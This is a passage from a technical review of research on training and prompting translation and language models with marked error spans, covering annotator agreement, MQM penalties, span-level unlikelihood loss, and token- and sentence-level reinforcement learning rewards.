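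All three translators first annotated the same 50 passages. On the 43 that nobody skipped, alpha was 0.306 for the share of tokens marked in each sentence but 0.466 for the tokens themselves. The first measure therefore understates how well the translators agreed about which words were wrong, and it may do the same for the ten annotators in the TED study. After discussing the results, the translators annotated 500 passages each. One marked 19% of the tokens on average and the others 9% and 10%, so even trained professionals with shared instructions had quite different thresholds for marking a word.

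The prompt enclosed the marked words in tags labelled "bad" and included five similar passages, each with its marked machine translation and a human reference. These examples could supply the right word, while a mark only shows that a word is wrong. Llama had translated "environment variable" as "Umweltvariable", which uses the German word for the natural environment. One example contained the same mistake alongside the correct "Umgebungsvariable", which Llama then copied.

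Berger and colleagues compared this prompt with two controls on 490 passages, each containing at least one marked error. In one control, the model translated from scratch. In the other, it corrected the existing translation without seeing any marks. Both controls included five similar examples. The original translations had a BLEU score of 28.9.

| Model and task | BLEU | Marked words changed | Unmarked words changed |
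| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, from scratch | 29.8 | – | – |
| Llama, correcting without marks | 29.8 | 7.3% | 1.8% |
| Llama, correcting with marks | 30.1 | 14.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-3.5, from scratch | 38.6 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5, correcting without marks | 39.1 | 76.7% | 15.9% |
| GPT-3.5, correcting with marks | 39.3 | 78.4% | 13.9% |

Correction with the marks scored only 0.2 or 0.3 BLEU points higher than correction without them. The marks doubled the share of marked words that Llama changed, but it still left about 85% of them unchanged. It also changed twice as many unmarked words, so its edits were no better targeted. Whether or not Llama was given the marks, it was about four times as likely to change a marked word as an unmarked one. Perhaps the marks served mainly as a signal that the translation needed more editing. GPT-3.5 became more selective with the marks, changing slightly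 more of the marked words and fewer of the others.

Three of the researchers also judged 100 sentences in which Llama had changed the most marked words. They found correct edits 67% of the time when the prompt contained marks and 32% of the time when it didn't. This difference is much bigger than the difference in BLEU, but these were the sentences with the most edits. The lower figure also includes cases where Llama made no edit, so many of the extra successes may have come from trying more often.

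### Telling the model where, or only how badly

The experiment by Berger and colleagues doesn't separate the effect of knowing where an error is from the effect of knowing that there is one. Ki and Carpuat (2024) come closer in *Guiding Large Language Models to Post-Edit Machine Translation with Error Annotations*. They used existing annotations in a scheme called MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), in which a person highlights an error, names its type and rates it as minor or major. They asked Llama 2 models to improve 1,000 flawed translations for each of three language pairs.

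In one example, the source sentence says that newer items "are bagged only", but the German translation says they come with luggage. The simplest prompt asked only for a better translation. Another added an overall score, such as 85 out of 100. The most detailed prompt quoted the words about luggage and called them a major mistranslation. In each test translation, a human had marked one such span.

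The table shows results for the model with 7 billion parameters. Each prompt included ten examples. The last two rows are for models that Ki and Carpuat trained on this kind of correction, with or without the marked errors. BLEU is again on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Method | Chinese–English | English–German | English–Russian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original translations | 47 | 45 | 43 |
| Prompt: improve this | 51 | 58 | 53 |
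| Prompt with a score | 51 | 55 | 53 |
| Prompt with the marked error | 51 | 56 | 49 |
| Trained without marked errors | 47 | 52 | 46 |
| Trained with marked errors | 53 | 56 | 51 |

With prompting alone, marking the error did not help, and in Russian it scored 4 points lower than simply asking the model to improve the text. In a smaller test on 200 translations, the model did as well or better when the prompt gave only the error's severity, without its position or type. Kreutzer and colleagues similarly found that telling a model how bad a sentence was worked nearly as well as telling it which words were bad.

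Models trained with errors marked, however, beat models trained without the marks by 4 to 6 points. A model can apparently learn to use the location of an error, even if it doesn't do so when the marks first appear in a prompt. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that marking a span helps more than a general request to do better. But the trained model needed over 16,000 annotated examples per language pair, and in German and Russian it still scored 2 points below the plain prompt with ten examples. A version trained on all three language pairs together scored slightly higher, at 59 in German and 52 in Russian.

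Bilingual raters mostly agreed that the trained models had improved the translations, although they disagreed in about 40 of the 150 ratings for Russian. The models also rewrote text that nobody had marked. Raters often liked the more natural wording, but some complained that it lost nuances of the source. When Ki and Carpuat prompted models without this training to improve 200 translations that annotators had judged error-free, the automatic scores fell slightly. Language models over-edit, as people do, but the prompt with detailed feedback was among those that led to the least over-editing.

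Spans marked by an automatic tool sometimes worked better than those marked by humans. With the 13-billion-parameter model and ten examples, the German score was 62 with the tool's marks and 58 with human marks. However, Ki and Carpuat gave the tool the reference translation, so its marks could reveal where a translation differed from the text used for scoring. The simulated user in 2018 had the same advantage.

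### Later tests

None of these later studies repeats the comparison of human marks with random marks and sentence scores in training. More recent work has mostly given marks, usually placed by a program, to a language model that edits the translation. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which the organizers supplied automatic error spans and quality scores and asked for corrections with as few changes as possible. The competing systems could improve translations, but keeping the changes small remained difficult even with that information. Programs that predict error spans also still performed much worse than human annotators.

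People still mark errors when a project needs a limited amount of reliable text. For *JobResQA* (2026), a set of test questions about résumés and job descriptions, native speakers marked errors in machine translations and wrote corrected versions. Claude Sonnet 4 then used this feedback as examples to find errors in other translations and refine them, so people did not have to mark every new one.

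The most informative recent comparison is Wang and Wu's *Diagnose, Then Repair* (2026), although its marks come from a language model. Claude Opus 4.5 marked errors in translations of shopping text, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 edited the translations. Wang and Wu scored the results with COMET, a trained metric that predicts human ratings. The unedited German translations scored 86.39. Editing with a basic list of error spans added 0.08. A more detailed rubric and suggested fixes raised the gain to 0.18. When the marking model could also consult similar passages from the company's stored translations, the gain rose to 3.54. For Chinese, the three gains were 0.21, 1.10 and 3.04.

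So the editor improved little when it was told where the errors were, and much more when the diagnosis drew on the right terms. The stored translations came from the same collection as the references, though, which may have inflated the gain. For Italian and Japanese, a metric that doesn't use references fell slightly while COMET rose by more than 3 points. Wang and Wu didn't test an editor that saw the stored passages but no error spans, so we can't tell from their results how much the spans contributed once the right terms were available.

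## Training directly on error spans marked by professional translators

Kreutzer and colleagues had to collect their own marks, and about 1,000 sentences were too few to show whether the position of a mark matters. A much larger set of marks already existed from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs a yearly competition between translation systems. Professional translators mark errors in the outputs so that researchers can rank the systems. Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024) trained translation models on those marks in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*. Lily Zhang, the first author, had also led the work on Targeted Negative Training.

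### How MQM turns marks into a score

The translators follow Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), the scheme behind the annotations that Ki and Carpuat put into prompts. It dates from 2014, and Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, adapted it to machine translation. Once a translator has given each highlighted error a category and a severity, a fixed formula adds up the penalties:

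| Error | Penalty |
| --- | --- |
| Non-translation (too garbled to separate the errors) | 25 |
| Major error | 5 |
| Minor error | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |

A passage with one major mistranslation, two clumsy phrases and a misplaced comma gets 5 + 1 + 1 + 0.1 = 7.1 points, and lower is better. The translator never rates the passage as a whole. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Error Span Annotation* that the total therefore grows with length. Repeating a passage that contains two major errors doubles the penalty from 10 to 20, although the translation is no worse.

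In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) find MQM's error categories unwieldy. The core version has 36 subcategories, and the full version has about 200. Annotators must choose between "Date format" and "Date/time", yet there is no category for a tautology, a common fault in Russian. Popov and colleagues also object that many errors fall between minor and major. This matters for training because the choice between the two labels changes the penalty by a factor of five.

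### How well professionals agree on spans

Most studies of error spans report agreement as an F1 score. If one translator marks 4 errors, another marks 6, and they agree on 3, F1 is $2 \cdot 3 / (4 + 6) = 0.6$. A score of 1 means they marked exactly the same errors. Unlike kappa, F1 does not correct for chance agreement.

In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) calculated F1 for the 2023 competition, in which three translators independently marked each passage. They averaged the figures over English–German and Chinese–English.

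| What has to match | F1 |
| --- | --- |
| Spans that share at least one character | 0.51 |
| The marked characters themselves | 0.43 |
| Overlapping spans, both labelled major | 0.45 |
| Overlapping spans, both labelled minor | 0.33 |
| Overlapping spans, both labelled mistranslation | 0.37 |
| Overlapping spans, both labelled awkward | 0.19 |
| Passages with no errors at all | 0.10 |

Even by the most generous measure, two professionals agree on only about half of their marks. They agree more about serious errors than about small ones. The last figure looks worse than it is because many of the passages are several sentences long, and a single doubtful comma is enough for a passage to count as containing an error.

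Some of the disagreement is over where an error begins and ends. In *LQM* (2026), a newer scheme based on MQM, two annotators marked 377 items, and their F1 was 0.82 when overlapping spans counted as matches but 0.44 when spans had to be identical.

A bigger problem is that translators miss errors. Kocmi and colleagues repeated part of the 2023 English–German campaign with ten other annotators, all experienced with MQM. The new group marked 0.53 errors per passage, whereas the original group had marked 3.37 in the same passages. 89% of the new group's spans overlapped with an original span, but the new spans covered only 32% of the original ones. When the annotators repeated the task two months later, only about 30% of their marks overlapped with their earlier ones.

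In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) had professional translators review finished annotations. Translators who unknowingly received their own marks kept more than 80% of them unchanged, but also marked new errors equal to 30% of the original number in Chinese–English and 41% in English–German. When reviewing a colleague's marks, translators deleted 25% in Chinese–English and 21% in English–German, and added new marks equal to more than half the original number. Reviewing also raised agreement between translators who had not seen each other's work. In Chinese–English, character F1, with half credit when the severities differed, rose from about 0.31 to as much as 0.37.

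But some translators accept whatever marks are already on the screen. Riley and colleagues planted random false error marks in a few documents, and the translators left 13% of them in place in Chinese–English and 25% in English–German. One translator left 79%. The share of a colleague's marks that people keep therefore slightly overstates how much they agree.

Annotators' time and skill greatly affect how many errors they find. Popov and colleagues had 13 professional translators re-annotate English–Russian output from the 2024 competition. The translators took a median of 6.3 minutes per passage and found 4.66 errors on average, compared with 34 seconds and 0.65 errors for the competition's annotators. They also used a new set of error categories and a five-point severity scale, but this scheme explains only part of the gap. A third group followed nearly the same instructions as the competition's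 annotators, took about two and a half minutes per passage, and found 3.34 errors.

Zhang and colleagues' training data included the 2020 and 2021 English–German annotations, for which *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators* (2024) reports a Krippendorff's alpha for spans of 0.456 in 2020 and 0.501 in 2021. Both values are below the usual cut-off of 0.667 but well above the 0.201 that Kreutzer and colleagues found for the amount marked per sentence.

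Most of the disagreement comes from missed errors, so a mark is stronger evidence that a word is wrong than a missing mark is that a word is right. In the simulation by Petrushkov and colleagues, the user marked *good* words, so overlooking one did little harm. In MQM, translators mark errors instead. An error they overlook looks just like correct text, and a training method that rewards unmarked words will reward it.

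### One penalty for the whole span

Zhang and colleagues call their method Training with Annotations (TWA). It builds on the unlikelihood loss, $-\log(1-p)$, which lowers the probability $p$ of an unwanted token, with less force as $p$ gets smaller. The simplest way to use a marked span would be to apply this loss to each of its tokens.

Their example of what can go wrong is the word "disguise", which the model writes as two tokens, "dis" and "guise". If a translator marks the word as an error, the mistake was starting it with "dis". The token "guise" is a reasonable continuation of "dis", so penalizing it would teach the model to misspell a common word.

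TWA therefore applies one penalty to the probability of the span as a whole, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{span}} = -\log(1 - P), \qquad P = \prod_{t \in \text{span}} p_t$$

Suppose the model gives "dis" a probability of 0.3, and "guise" a probability of 0.9 after "dis". The whole word then has probability $P = 0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.27$, and the loss is $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$. Penalizing the two tokens separately would give a loss of $-\log 0.7 - \log 0.1 \approx 2.66$, most of it from "guise", which isn't the source of the error.

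Differentiating the span loss gives the downward push on each token's logit:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{span}}}{\partial z_t} = \frac{P\,(1 - p_t)}{1 - P}$$

For a span of one token, $P = p_t$ and the push is $p_t$, as before. For "disguise", the two approaches distribute the blame very differently:

| Token | Probability | Push with separate penalties | Push with one span penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
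| "dis" | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| "guise" | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.04 |

The span penalty pushes the probability of "dis" down seven times as hard as that of "guise". TWA thus avoids the simplification in Targeted Negative Training, which treated every token of an unwanted phrase as bad, and it does so without requiring anyone to mark which token in the span was wrong.

However, the split depends on the model's confidence, not on the translator's knowledge. A token that the model considered nearly certain gets little of the push. That works for "guise", but if the model had been 95% sure of a wrong first token and unsure of the second, most of the push would fall on the second.

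The width of the span also matters. Suppose a second translator highlights "his disguise", and the model gave "his" a probability of 0.5. $P$ drops to 0.135, the push on "dis" falls from 0.26 to 0.11, and the correct word "his" gets a push of 0.08. A wider span therefore weakens the training signal and spreads it over correct words, even though both translators noticed the same error.

### Severity and the text after an error

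Zhang and colleagues multiply each span's loss by a weight $w_s$ based on its MQM penalty, so a major error counts five times as much as a minor one. They cap the weight for non-translation at 5 instead of 25, presumably to keep a few very bad outputs from dominating training.

Unmarked tokens get ordinary next-token training, but only up to the first error. The loss for one translation is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TWA}} = \sum_{t \,<\, \text{first error}} -\log p_t \;+ \sum_{s \in \text{error spans}} w_s \big[-\log(1 - P_s)\big]$$

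This formula omits what Zhang and colleagues call off-trajectory tokens, the unmarked ones after the first error. Each of these tokens continues a prefix that already contains a mistake, so the model should not have been writing from that prefix.

Such tokens can be misleading. Suppose a system translates "The pan is old. It belongs to my aunt" into German as "Der Topf ist alt. Er gehört meiner Tante." "Topf" means pot, so the translator marks "Der Topf". She leaves "Er" unmarked because it is the correct pronoun for "Topf", which is masculine. But the correct word for pan, "Pfanne", is feminine and takes the pronoun "Sie". A model trained on the unmarked tokens here would learn to translate this "It" as "Er". TWA neither rewards nor penalizes the token.

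The rule also discards good text. "Gehört meiner Tante" is a correct translation of "belongs to my aunt" even if the noun before it is wrong. If a translation contains $n$ errors at random positions, on average only $1/(n+1)$ of it comes before the first one. That is half of the text with one error and a quarter with three. Ordinary training therefore uses more text from the beginnings of translations than from the ends, except in translations with no marked errors, which it uses in full.

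If a translator misses an error after the first marked one, it does no harm, because TWA ignores all unmarked text from that point on. But if the missed error comes before the first mark, TWA trains on it as correct text. A false mark near the start, even one made only because a translator disliked a phrase, makes TWA ignore the unmarked text in the rest of the translation.

### What Zhang and colleagues tested

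The experiments used a translation model with 602 million parameters and marks from the 2020 and 2021 competitions, on about 28,000 English–German and 31,000 Chinese–English outputs. The outputs came from the systems that had entered the competitions, so the model was learning from other systems' errors, which explains the paper's title.

Even when the marked errors come from other systems, the loss still concentrates on mistakes that the model might plausibly make itself, because the push on a span is roughly proportional to its probability when that probability is small. If another system wrote "disguise" and this model would do so only once in a thousand cases, the penalty has almost no effect.

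Several systems also translated each source text. Marking "Topf" as an error doesn't teach the model that the right word is "Pfanne", but ordinary training on another system's output does if that system used "Pfanne" before making any mistake.

The first alternative was filtered fine-tuning, which trains in the usual way but only on the better translations, so it loses the good parts of the rejected ones. The second was DPO on preference pairs built from the same data. DPO uses the bad translations but treats their correct words and their errors alike. In the version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, Zhang and colleagues report that TWA outperformed both on the two language pairs.

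These comparisons change the loss as well as the information, so they can't show that the positions of the marks made the difference. Zhang and colleagues also included a version that applies the same type of loss to the whole sequence, which is closer to the control that Kreutzer and colleagues ran when they reduced their marks to one score per sentence. But this version pushes each token much more weakly, because its loss depends on $P$, the product of all the token probabilities, which is tiny for a long sequence. For a 30-token translation in which every token has a probability of 0.8, $P$ is about 0.0012, and the push on each token is about 0.00025. A mark on one of those tokens would push it with a force of 0.8, over 3,000 times as much. Unless something compensates for length, a whole-sequence unlikelihood loss hardly trains the model. Shuffling the marks within each translation would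 be a fairer test here too.

The evaluation relied on automatic metrics. Almaghout and colleagues note that neural metrics are language models fine-tuned on human evaluation data, so they may miss the same kinds of errors as the annotators whose marks trained the translation model. Metric scores and human judgments can also differ on whether a model has improved, as later work at Google showed.

### From human marks to predicted marks

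TWA trains a model on a fixed set of human annotations. Later work on large language models has mostly used programs that predict error spans, because a program can mark new outputs throughout training. Researchers then use the human annotations to train or test the program.

In *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024) used xCOMET, which predicts error spans and their severities, to give each token its own reward during reinforcement learning. The reward depends on the severity of the span the token belongs to. They first tried several reward scales on a 1.3-billion-parameter English-to-French translation model. The last column gives the COMET score, where higher is better.

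| Reward scale | Correct | Minor | Major | Critical | COMET |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MQM weights | 0 | −1 | −5 | −25 | 85.97 |
| MQM weights, turned positive | 25 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 82.20 |
| Right or wrong only | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 85.87 |
| Gradual, all negative | −1 | −2 | −4 | −8 | 85.90 |
| Gradual, all positive | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 87.17 |

Ordinary fine-tuning scored 86.01, and reinforcement learning with one reward per sentence from the same spans scored 86.08. Marking individual tokens therefore brought no benefit with the standard MQM weights. Only the last scale did better, which Ramos and colleagues credit to its gradual steps. But the all-negative scale is just as gradual and did no better than the MQM weights. The improvement apparently required both gradual steps and a positive reward for correct words. Weights that work for ranking systems are evidently not a safe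 choice for training them.

ChrF, a metric of overlapping character sequences, fell from 67.6 after ordinary fine-tuning to 60.1 with the winning scale, even though BLEU rose. Ramos and colleagues suggest that the training favours token-level features over character-level accuracy, but this doesn't explain much.

The method also worked on larger models. On English–German texts from 2024, the 7-billion-parameter Tower model scored 74.66 on COMET with token rewards and 72.41 with sentence rewards from the same spans. For the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, the scores were 71.12 and 70.39. Human ratings were mixed. On 200 translations by the smaller model, one translator rated token and sentence rewards almost equally, at 66.9 and 66.8 out of 100 on average, and the other preferred sentence rewards by 57.6 to 56.1. In a second test with Tower that included much longer passages, token rewards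 led by 2.3 points, and the advantage was larger for long texts, where credit assignment is harder.

Google's *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a more elaborate system. Google trained a 27-billion-parameter model, AutoMQM, on the MQM marks from 2020 to 2023 to mark errors in new translations. Other reward models scored whole translations, and the training algorithm gave every token the same credit for those scores. It then added token-level rewards based on AutoMQM's error spans and on a second program's marks on phrases a native speaker wouldn't write. A correct word in a mediocre translation could therefore get more credit than a wrong word next to it.

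Professional translators assessed the resulting model with MQM in ten language pairs. Its average penalty was lower than that of the original 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 for English–Italian (1.8 against 2.5) and English–Marathi (3.1 against 4.7), but higher for Japanese–English (13.4 against 11.6), an increase Google traced to mistranslated names. For English–German the penalty was nearly the same (2.3 against 2.2), although an automatic metric had shown a clear improvement on a different test set, with the error score falling from 1.63 to 1.19. Google had also used that metric as a reward during training. Since the project combined new fine-tuning data with five kinds of reward, its results don't show how much the error spans contributed.

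Programs of this kind are still poor at finding errors. In the 2025 competition, according to Almaghout and colleagues, the best reached a character F1 of 9% to 13%, compared with 47% for human annotators. A model trained on predicted spans will therefore often be penalized in the wrong place or not at all. Such training still works somewhat better than expected, possibly because reinforcement learning averages over many outputs, so scattered false marks partly cancel, though a consistent bias in the program would not.

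People can also correct automatic error marks before anyone trains a model on them. Riley and colleagues gave translators annotations from two automatic systems, which had marked far fewer errors than human annotators, who marked 2.7 times as many. The translators deleted about a quarter of the automatic marks and added about 1.7 to 2 new ones for each mark they had been given. The corrected annotations generally agreed better with carefully reviewed human annotations than those made from scratch did, and the work took 12% less time for Chinese–English and 2% less for English–German.

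## Marked error spans as the source of several reward models

Google combined five kinds of reward in TranslateGemma but didn't test how much each one contributed. Wu and colleagues had done so in 2023 for their method, Fine-Grained RLHF, which uses a similar combination. Crowd workers marked several kinds of fault in answers to questions, and the researchers trained a separate reward model for each kind. They used these models together in reinforcement learning, then removed them one at a time to see what changed. Their language models, T5-large and GPT-2 large, have fewer than a billion parameters each, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. The conflicts they found between the rewards are more useful, because they result largely from adding the rewards together.

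### What the workers marked

The questions came from ASQA, a collection of factual questions that can have more than one answer. For example, Canada's prime minister in 1920 was Robert Borden until July and Arthur Meighen after that. Each question came with Wikipedia passages containing relevant facts. Wu and colleagues trained T5-large on 1,000 human-written answers and had it answer the remaining questions. They chose 15 workers from about 70 submissions to a trial task. These workers annotated one answer to each of about 3,350 questions to create the QA-Feedback dataset.

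Workers saw the question, the passages, a human-written answer and the model's answer. They highlighted anything in the model's answer that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, or that the passages contradicted or didn't support. They were asked to keep each highlight as short as possible and give it one label. If text was irrelevant, they didn't check whether it was true. For missing information, they entered the numbers of the passage sentences that the answer should have used, whereas annotators in the TED study had no way to mark a missing word. Finally, they corrected the answer with as few edits as possible.

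Irrelevance, repetition and incoherence made up 76% of the highlights. Factual errors made up the other 24%, partly because workers didn't check the facts in irrelevant text. Three quarters of the answers were missing something.

Two workers who annotated the same answer often chose different boundaries for their highlights, but they agreed much more often about larger units. They agreed 83% of the time on whether a sub-sentence (a part of a sentence between commas or semicolons) contained irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, 92% of the time on whether a sentence contained a factual error, and 85% of the time on whether an answer was missing anything. Wu and colleagues therefore trained their reward models on these units instead of the exact highlights.

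Relevance can change at a comma, which is a reason to judge it in smaller units than those used for factual accuracy. But judging each sub-sentence as a whole still loses the exact position of the error, even when the worker marked it correctly.

The agreement figures are raw percentages, not corrected for chance. In the training data, 48% of sub-sentences had a relevance error, so two workers labelling at random at that rate would agree about half the time, which makes kappa roughly 0.66. For missing information, chance agreement is about 62.5% and kappa is about 0.6.

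### How the rewards add up

All three reward models started from Longformer, a small language model designed to read long inputs. The relevance model outputs +1 for a sub-sentence it classifies as error-free and −1 otherwise. The factual model does the same for each sentence but also reads the passages.

The completeness model gives the whole answer a single score. Its training data came from the workers' corrections. For each question, a program sampled four new answers and compared the passage sentences they drew on with those used in the corrected answer. It then paired more complete answers with less complete ones, and the model learned from these pairs as an ordinary preference reward model does.

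During reinforcement learning, each reward arrives at the last token of the unit it judges. If reward model $k$ divides an answer $y$ into segments, and segment $j$ ends at token $T_j^k$, the reward at token $t$ is

$$r_t = \sum_k \sum_j \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x, y, j) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{P_{\text{init}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The reward at each token is the sum of the scores of any segments that end there, each multiplied by the weight of its reward model, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The symbol $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Wu and colleagues used weights of 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness.

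One of their examples asks whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The model answers "It takes longer for water to boil at high altitudes," which the factual model classifies as false. It then adds, correctly, that water boils at a lower temperature there. Suppose the completeness model gives the answer a score of 1. Leaving out the drift penalty, the rewards are:

| Where the reward arrives | Relevance | Facts | Completeness | Total |
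| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End of the first sentence | +0.3 | −0.5 | – | −0.2 |
| End of the second sentence | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | +1.1 |

In the same example, an ordinary preference reward model gives the answer −0.35 at its last token and nothing before that.

PPO adjusts tokens according to the difference between these rewards and its prediction model's forecast. If the model predicted +0.8 for the first sentence, as a relevant and true sentence would earn, the result at the full stop is 1.0 worse than predicted. PPO passes this shortfall back to earlier tokens, and with this experiment's settings it shrinks by 5% per token. The wrong word, "longer", comes eight tokens before the full stop (counting each word as one token), so it gets about −0.66, while the harmless full stop gets −1.0.

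If the prediction model has learned to recognize the mistake, its prediction drops at the word "longer" and most of the penalty arrives there instead. Otherwise, training still has to find the wrong word by averaging over many samples, but it only has to search one sentence rather than the whole answer.

### Accuracy, cost and results

The three reward models had accuracies of 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%, while the one trained on ordinary preferences reached 57.2%. That looks like a clear victory for detailed marks, but the models were doing different tasks:

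| Reward model | What it decides | Accuracy | Accuracy from guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance | Does this sub-sentence have an error? | 69.6% | about 52% |
| Facts | Does this sentence have an error? | 77.8% | about 68% |
| Completeness | Which of two answers leaves out less? | 70.9% | 50% |
| Preference | Which of two answers did a worker prefer? | 57.2% | 50% |

For the models that classify errors, guessing means always choosing the more common label in the training data. About two thirds of the training sentences for the factual model had no factual error, so its 77.8% accuracy is only about 10 points better than guessing.

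The completeness and preference models both compare two answers, but a program built the completeness pairs by a fixed rule, while workers choosing the better answer may weigh the answers' faults differently each time. Wu and colleagues interpret the preference model's low score as a sign that overall quality is more ambiguous than a specific fault, which is probably right. But the score doesn't show that marks are more accurate than preferences, because the two kinds of labels differ.

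Workers spent about six minutes per question whether they marked and corrected one answer or compared four answers in pairs, and they earned about $1.65 per question for either task. Writing an answer from scratch took about 15 minutes. However, the workers had the relevant passages and a human-written answer in front of them, and checking facts would take much longer if they had to find the sources themselves.

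The same workers then judged answers to 200 new questions. They rated Fine-Grained RLHF better overall than ordinary preference training in 30.5% of cases (61 wins) and worse in 24.5% (49 losses), with the rest tied. Two equally good models would produce a gap at least this big more than a quarter of the time. The evidence of improvement on specific faults is stronger. Answers from the model trained with Fine-Grained RLHF were more complete in 19.5% of comparisons and less complete in 9.5%, and workers found fewer factual errors in them.

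Preference training made some answers worse. The relevance reward model classified 51.3% of sub-sentences as free of errors before reinforcement learning, 48.2% after preference training, and 51.3% after training with the three rewards. The share of sentences without factual errors rose from 74.9% to 78.1% with preferences and to 81.6% with the three rewards. The three-reward model was trained on these same reward models, so its high scores are partly expected, but human annotators found the same pattern.

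Fine-Grained RLHF separates kinds of fault, gives rewards earlier and uses a different kind of annotation at the same time, so the experiment doesn't show that the result came from knowing *where* the errors were. A useful control would have kept the same three reward models but given their combined score only at the last token.

### Scoring toxicity sentence by sentence

A second experiment comes closer to that control. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 large to continue web text without becoming toxic. Their only source of reward was Perspective, an automatic tool that scores text from 0 (not toxic) to 1 (toxic). Nobody marked spans for this experiment, but Perspective was trained on human toxicity ratings of millions of texts from online platforms.

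In the ordinary version, the model received 1 minus the toxicity score after finishing its text. In the finer version, it received a reward after each sentence, equal to the toxicity score before that sentence minus the score after it:

$$R_j = \text{tox}(y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}) - \text{tox}(y_1, \dots, y_j)$$

Here $y_j$ is the $j$th sentence. Suppose the score starts at 0 and is 0.05 after the first sentence, 0.60 after the second and 0.50 after the third. The rewards are −0.05, −0.55 and +0.10, so the second sentence receives the largest penalty. The third receives a small reward only because it dilutes the text, although it does nothing to repair the insult in the second.

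Adding up the sentence rewards cancels the intermediate scores, leaving the starting score minus the final score, here −0.50. The ordinary version gives +0.50 for the same text. The totals differ by a fixed amount that the model can't influence, so the finer version changes when the model receives the reward but not how complete texts are ranked.

Giving rewards after each sentence, rather than once at the end, seems to have helped. The researchers sampled four continuations of each prompt and averaged the toxicity score of the most toxic one over all prompts. The original model scored 0.192, compared with 0.130 after training with one final reward and 0.081 with sentence rewards. Sentence rewards also reduced toxicity in fewer training steps and gave better perplexity, which the researchers used as a rough measure of fluency (9.77 against 11.75).

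This is better evidence than the question-answering experiment that a more precise reward helps, even for texts of at most 48 tokens. The comparison is imperfect because Wu and colleagues tuned the drift penalty separately and ended up with a weaker one for the sentence rewards. Perspective also supplied both the rewards and the final scores, so the model may partly have learned to avoid wording that Perspective scores badly. Researchers won't be able to repeat the test exactly after December 31, 2026, when Perspective will shut down, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) discusses the lessons for research that used it as a measuring tool.

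The method works with any program that can score unfinished text. It turns judgements of whole texts into rewards for individual sentences, but it has to run the scorer once per sentence.

### Someone has to choose the weights

With several rewards, the language model can improve on one by getting worse on another. Wu and colleagues removed each reward model in turn and trained the language model again. The table shows the three reward models' scores on the development questions; higher scores are better.

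| Reward removed | Sub-sentences without relevance errors | Sentences without factual errors | Completeness score | Average length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.27 | 102 |
| Relevance | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.74 | 179 |
| Facts | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.18 | 78 |
| Completeness | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.12 | 94 |

One question was how much it cost to raise the *Costa Concordia*, a cruise ship that ran aground in 2012. The passages gave only the total cost of the disaster, about $2 billion, which included compensation and scrapping. Without the factual reward, the model answered directly that raising the ship had cost $2 billion. Without the relevance reward, it described the salvage at length and gave the total twice.

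The formula explains much of the change in length. Suppose the model copies a true but irrelevant sentence with no commas from a passage. The sentence earns +0.5 for being true and loses 0.3 for being irrelevant, so padding the answer still gains 0.2. Without the relevance reward, the same sentence gains the full 0.5. With it, a sentence with several irrelevant parts is penalized for each one, which limits the padding.

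Changing the weights has a similar effect. When Wu and colleagues raised the relevance weight from 0.3 to 0.4, the average length on the test questions fell from 99 to 75, and the share of sentences without factual errors fell from 81.6% to 76.0%. With a weight of 0.2, the average length rose to 110 and the share of sentences without factual errors to 86.0%, but only 42.5% of sub-sentences were free of relevance errors.

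Wu and colleagues present the choice of reward weights as a way to customize a model, since some people want a short answer and others want background. But it also means that the marks alone don't determine what the model should do, because the developers have to decide whether a missing fact is worse than an irrelevant sentence. Workers make that decision themselves when they choose between two answers. The researchers tried different weights and settled on a combination that let all three rewards rise during training, which is sensible but is weak evidence of what readers want. They also note that each new task needs its own fault types and units, which take considerable work to define.

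### Good and poor spans from a language model

*Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also rewards parts of an answer, but uses GPT-4o to mark them. GPT-4o first reasons about a response, then writes a short critique and quotes the phrases it considers good or poor based on that critique. For summaries, it can choose at most two of each. A program finds the quoted phrases in the text and gives each token +1 if it is in a good phrase, −1 if it is in a poor phrase and 0 otherwise.

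The researchers then train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to produce the same kind of critique and marks. This reward model marks new outputs during training, and PPO uses the marks as rewards, along with the usual drift penalty.

Their example shows the familiar problem with omissions. GPT-4o criticizes a summary for leaving out an author's worry that publishers may reject a manuscript, but the phrases it marks as poor are "first time author" and "finding a good editor". The prompt allows this because it counts a phrase as poor if more important content could replace it. The penalty makes room for the missing point but doesn't show what to write instead.

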